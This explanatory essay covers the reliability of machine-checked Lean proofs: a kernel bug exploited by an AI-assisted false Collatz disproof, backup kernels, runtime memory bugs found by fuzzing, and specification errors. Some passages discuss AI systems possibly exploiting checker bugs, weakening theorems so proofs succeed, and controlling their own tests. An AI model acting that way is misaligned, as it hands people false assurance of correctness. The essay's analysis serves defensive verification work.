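The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and otherwise tripling it and adding one, always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, which he had produced with AI help. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

The disproof was false, and *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Lean lets users define a type of data in terms of itself, such as a folder that contains a list of folders. To process such a definition, the kernel builds a simplified helper type. If the definition had a parameter that its contents never used, the helper type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could put a nonsensical expression there and use it to prove "False", from which every statement follows.

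An author could trigger the bug only by writing code that sends a definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression. De Moura opposes banning such code. An attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

Three days after Kumar's disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of "False" and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. nanoda had a different bug, which its developer had fixed a week earlier, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. People who rely on a second kernel therefore need to keep it up to date.

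Lean (2026) warned that the Collatz bug also affected people who used Comparator. That made it more serious than a bug Lean had fixed six days earlier, which could be exploited only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator avoids this by checking an exported copy of the proof, which contains only data. A security notice from Openwall (2026) compares the Collatz bug to a supply-chain attack, because a malicious dependency could pass false theorems on to every project that uses it.

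In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) draws a different lesson. He created Isabelle, a proof assistant whose kernel doesn't need to store whole proofs. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel, and he compares stored proofs to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI system to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes, and that nanoda caught every one the system found. These deliberate searches don't refute Paulson's claim about past errors, but they show that a second kernel can catch errors that the first misses. Outsiders can run that second check only if the proof is stored.

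According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by October Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all in a sandbox. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it can't accept a proof of "False" as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work closely, then used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A fault in Lean's compiler could affect con-leche, but the Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same fault.

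This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The circularity would matter only if the proof contained a mistake that also happened to exploit an undiscovered bug in the official kernel. Deliberate cheating by AI agents seems rare so far. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

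Bugs can also occur in the software around the kernel. Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exploited a fault in Lean's function for extracting pieces of text, not in the kernel's logic.

### The program that runs

A correct theorem about a program doesn't cover everything that happens when it runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzzing experiment on lean-zip. The researcher removed all the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on finding bugs in code it knew to be verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzing programs for about 19 hours. One of the two bugs it found was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory.

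To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$. Computers with 64-bit processors do this arithmetic modulo $2^{64}$, so when $n$ is $2^{64} - 1$,

$$(24 + 2^{64} - 1) \bmod 2^{64} = 23.$$

The runtime would reserve 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file with a declared content size of $2^{64} - 1$ bytes could trigger this. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this fault. No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed it, because all of those theorems assume that the runtime works.

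The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the list of files inside an archive. It used the size recorded in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte archive could make the program request more memory than the computer had and crash. lean-zip has no theorems about this part. If the photo service adopted the library because it was "verified", any stranger could still crash its upload page with such an archive.

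The gap is wider when the proof concerns a separate model of the program that an AI wrote after reading the code. The model may leave out an error case, and the proof will still succeed. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test called SysMoBench, in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude largely reproduced a general model from the appendix of a well-known paper. The resulting model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, the formal models scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the real system.

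Teams can narrow this gap in several ways. A fixed program can translate the code into the proof assistant's language, so people can correct each translation mistake once for all programs. A team can also use differential testing to compare the model with the real program, as Cedar's developers do, or prove theorems about the compiled program, as in the study of 123 libraries. Keles favours this last approach but points out that people must still trust a description of the processor and of how Linux runs programs.

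### Machine time and reading time

Large mathematical proofs show what it costs to check machine-written proofs at a scale that few software projects have reached.

| Proof in Lean | Lines | Measured cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | Compiling took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, on 96 cores |
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17 million | After compiling and exporting: 3 minutes with con-leche on 64 threads, 28 minutes with nanoda on 80 |
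| Riemann hypothesis, shortened | 76,000 | 5 hours to compare the statements and run six kernels |
| Riemann hypothesis for zeros up to a height of 100 million | 240 million | More than 240,000 processor hours to build |

The Fermat figures come from Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), and those for the original Riemann proof come from Sutherland. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the figures for the partial result in the last row. Researchers built that result on a supercomputer, and the same work would take more than 100 days on a 96-core machine.

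The shortened proof appeared five days after the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all six kernels accepted it. Checking took five hours, compared with three minutes for the original, but the times are not comparable because only the longer run included Lean's own kernels, which use one thread at a time. Those kernels were still checking the original proof's 62-gigabyte export when Sutherland last updated his results for it, about five hours after compilation had finished.

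The kernel checks the proof without a person having to read it. It applies the same rules to each step, so a proof that is twice as long takes roughly twice the computing, which more computers or a faster kernel can provide. People still have to read the definitions, because these determine what the theorem means, and no program can check whether that is what people intended.

For the Riemann proof, there was very little to read. Of its 175,187 files, pengowray, in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, identifies two that contain the whole claim, and the main statement was already in Mathlib. In ordinary notation it is

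$$\zeta(s) = 0,\; s \ne 1,\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every complex number $s$, where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function. Shortening the proof by a factor of more than 200 left the theorem statements unchanged, so nobody had to review them again.

Other statements take much longer to read. The Xena post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, in Lean. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions for its meaning. If an expert could carefully check 200 lines an hour, those definitions would take 28 hours, however fast the kernel checked the proof. The Xena author had not met anyone who claimed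 to have checked them all.

Machine time can still become a limit. De Moura says that exporting a whole proof and giving it to other kernels will not work for the largest planned libraries, which could exceed a billion lines. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed. New kernels can also lack features that a proof needs. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the original Riemann proof, because they did not yet support one type of data in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

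### Is specification the new bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus cite research to support their view that specification is now the hard part of verification. In one study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean, and 89.5% of the translations compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both figures are shares of all the translations, about a third of those that compiled differed in meaning from the original. In another study, specifications that language models wrote for Verus, the Rust verification tool, accepted wrong outputs, rejected correct ones and left out assumptions about the input. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

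If judges with that miss rate reviewed the statements from the first study and rejected none of the faithful ones, about one in nine of the statements they approved would still be wrong. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies involved different tasks, but an error rate like that is a poor basis for letting one model write a specification and another approve it.

FaithformBench found that every specially trained translation model it tested sometimes changed a false statement into a provable one, and that the models best at translating true statements did this most. An agent asked to complete a proof has a similar incentive to weaken the theorem. A separate person or program should therefore set the specification, just as an agent should not control the tests on its own code.

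One way to reduce the amount of specification that people have to write or read is to test the specification. A team can collect wrong programs, such as the compressor that leaves files unchanged, and ask an AI model to prove that each one meets the specification. Every successful proof reveals a missing requirement. Now that proofs take little effort to produce, a team could try hundreds of wrong programs, though it would learn only about the kinds of mistakes it had thought to include.

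A proof can also be evidence for its own specification. The Xena author considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its definitions are right. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. This works because the theorem is so strong. Even so, a definition that was too broad could go undetected, and a weak theorem, such as the one about compression, gives almost no evidence about what its author intended.

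If a trusted version of a program already exists, developers can prove that a new version behaves the same way, as Theorem did when translating a textbook and Breitner did with con-ron. Someone still has to check the definition of "the same", but doesn't have to check a full specification of the program.

Shared libraries spread the work of reading over many projects. Experts in Lean and number theory had already carefully reviewed Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so the people who checked Alpöge's proof could use it immediately. The statement of the Hodge conjecture needs so much extra code because Mathlib still lacks some of the definitions. CSLib, a newer project with a steering committee from Amazon, Google DeepMind and several universities, aims to provide a similar foundation for computer science. A mistake in a shared definition affects every project that uses it, but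 many more readers might notice it.

These methods work best for requirements that many programs share, such as a file format, a processor's instructions or the absence of crashes. People only have to specify those requirements once. No library specifies how large an album in the photo service may become, who may open it, or what a user should see when the service refuses a file, so the service's developers would still have to decide these things themselves.
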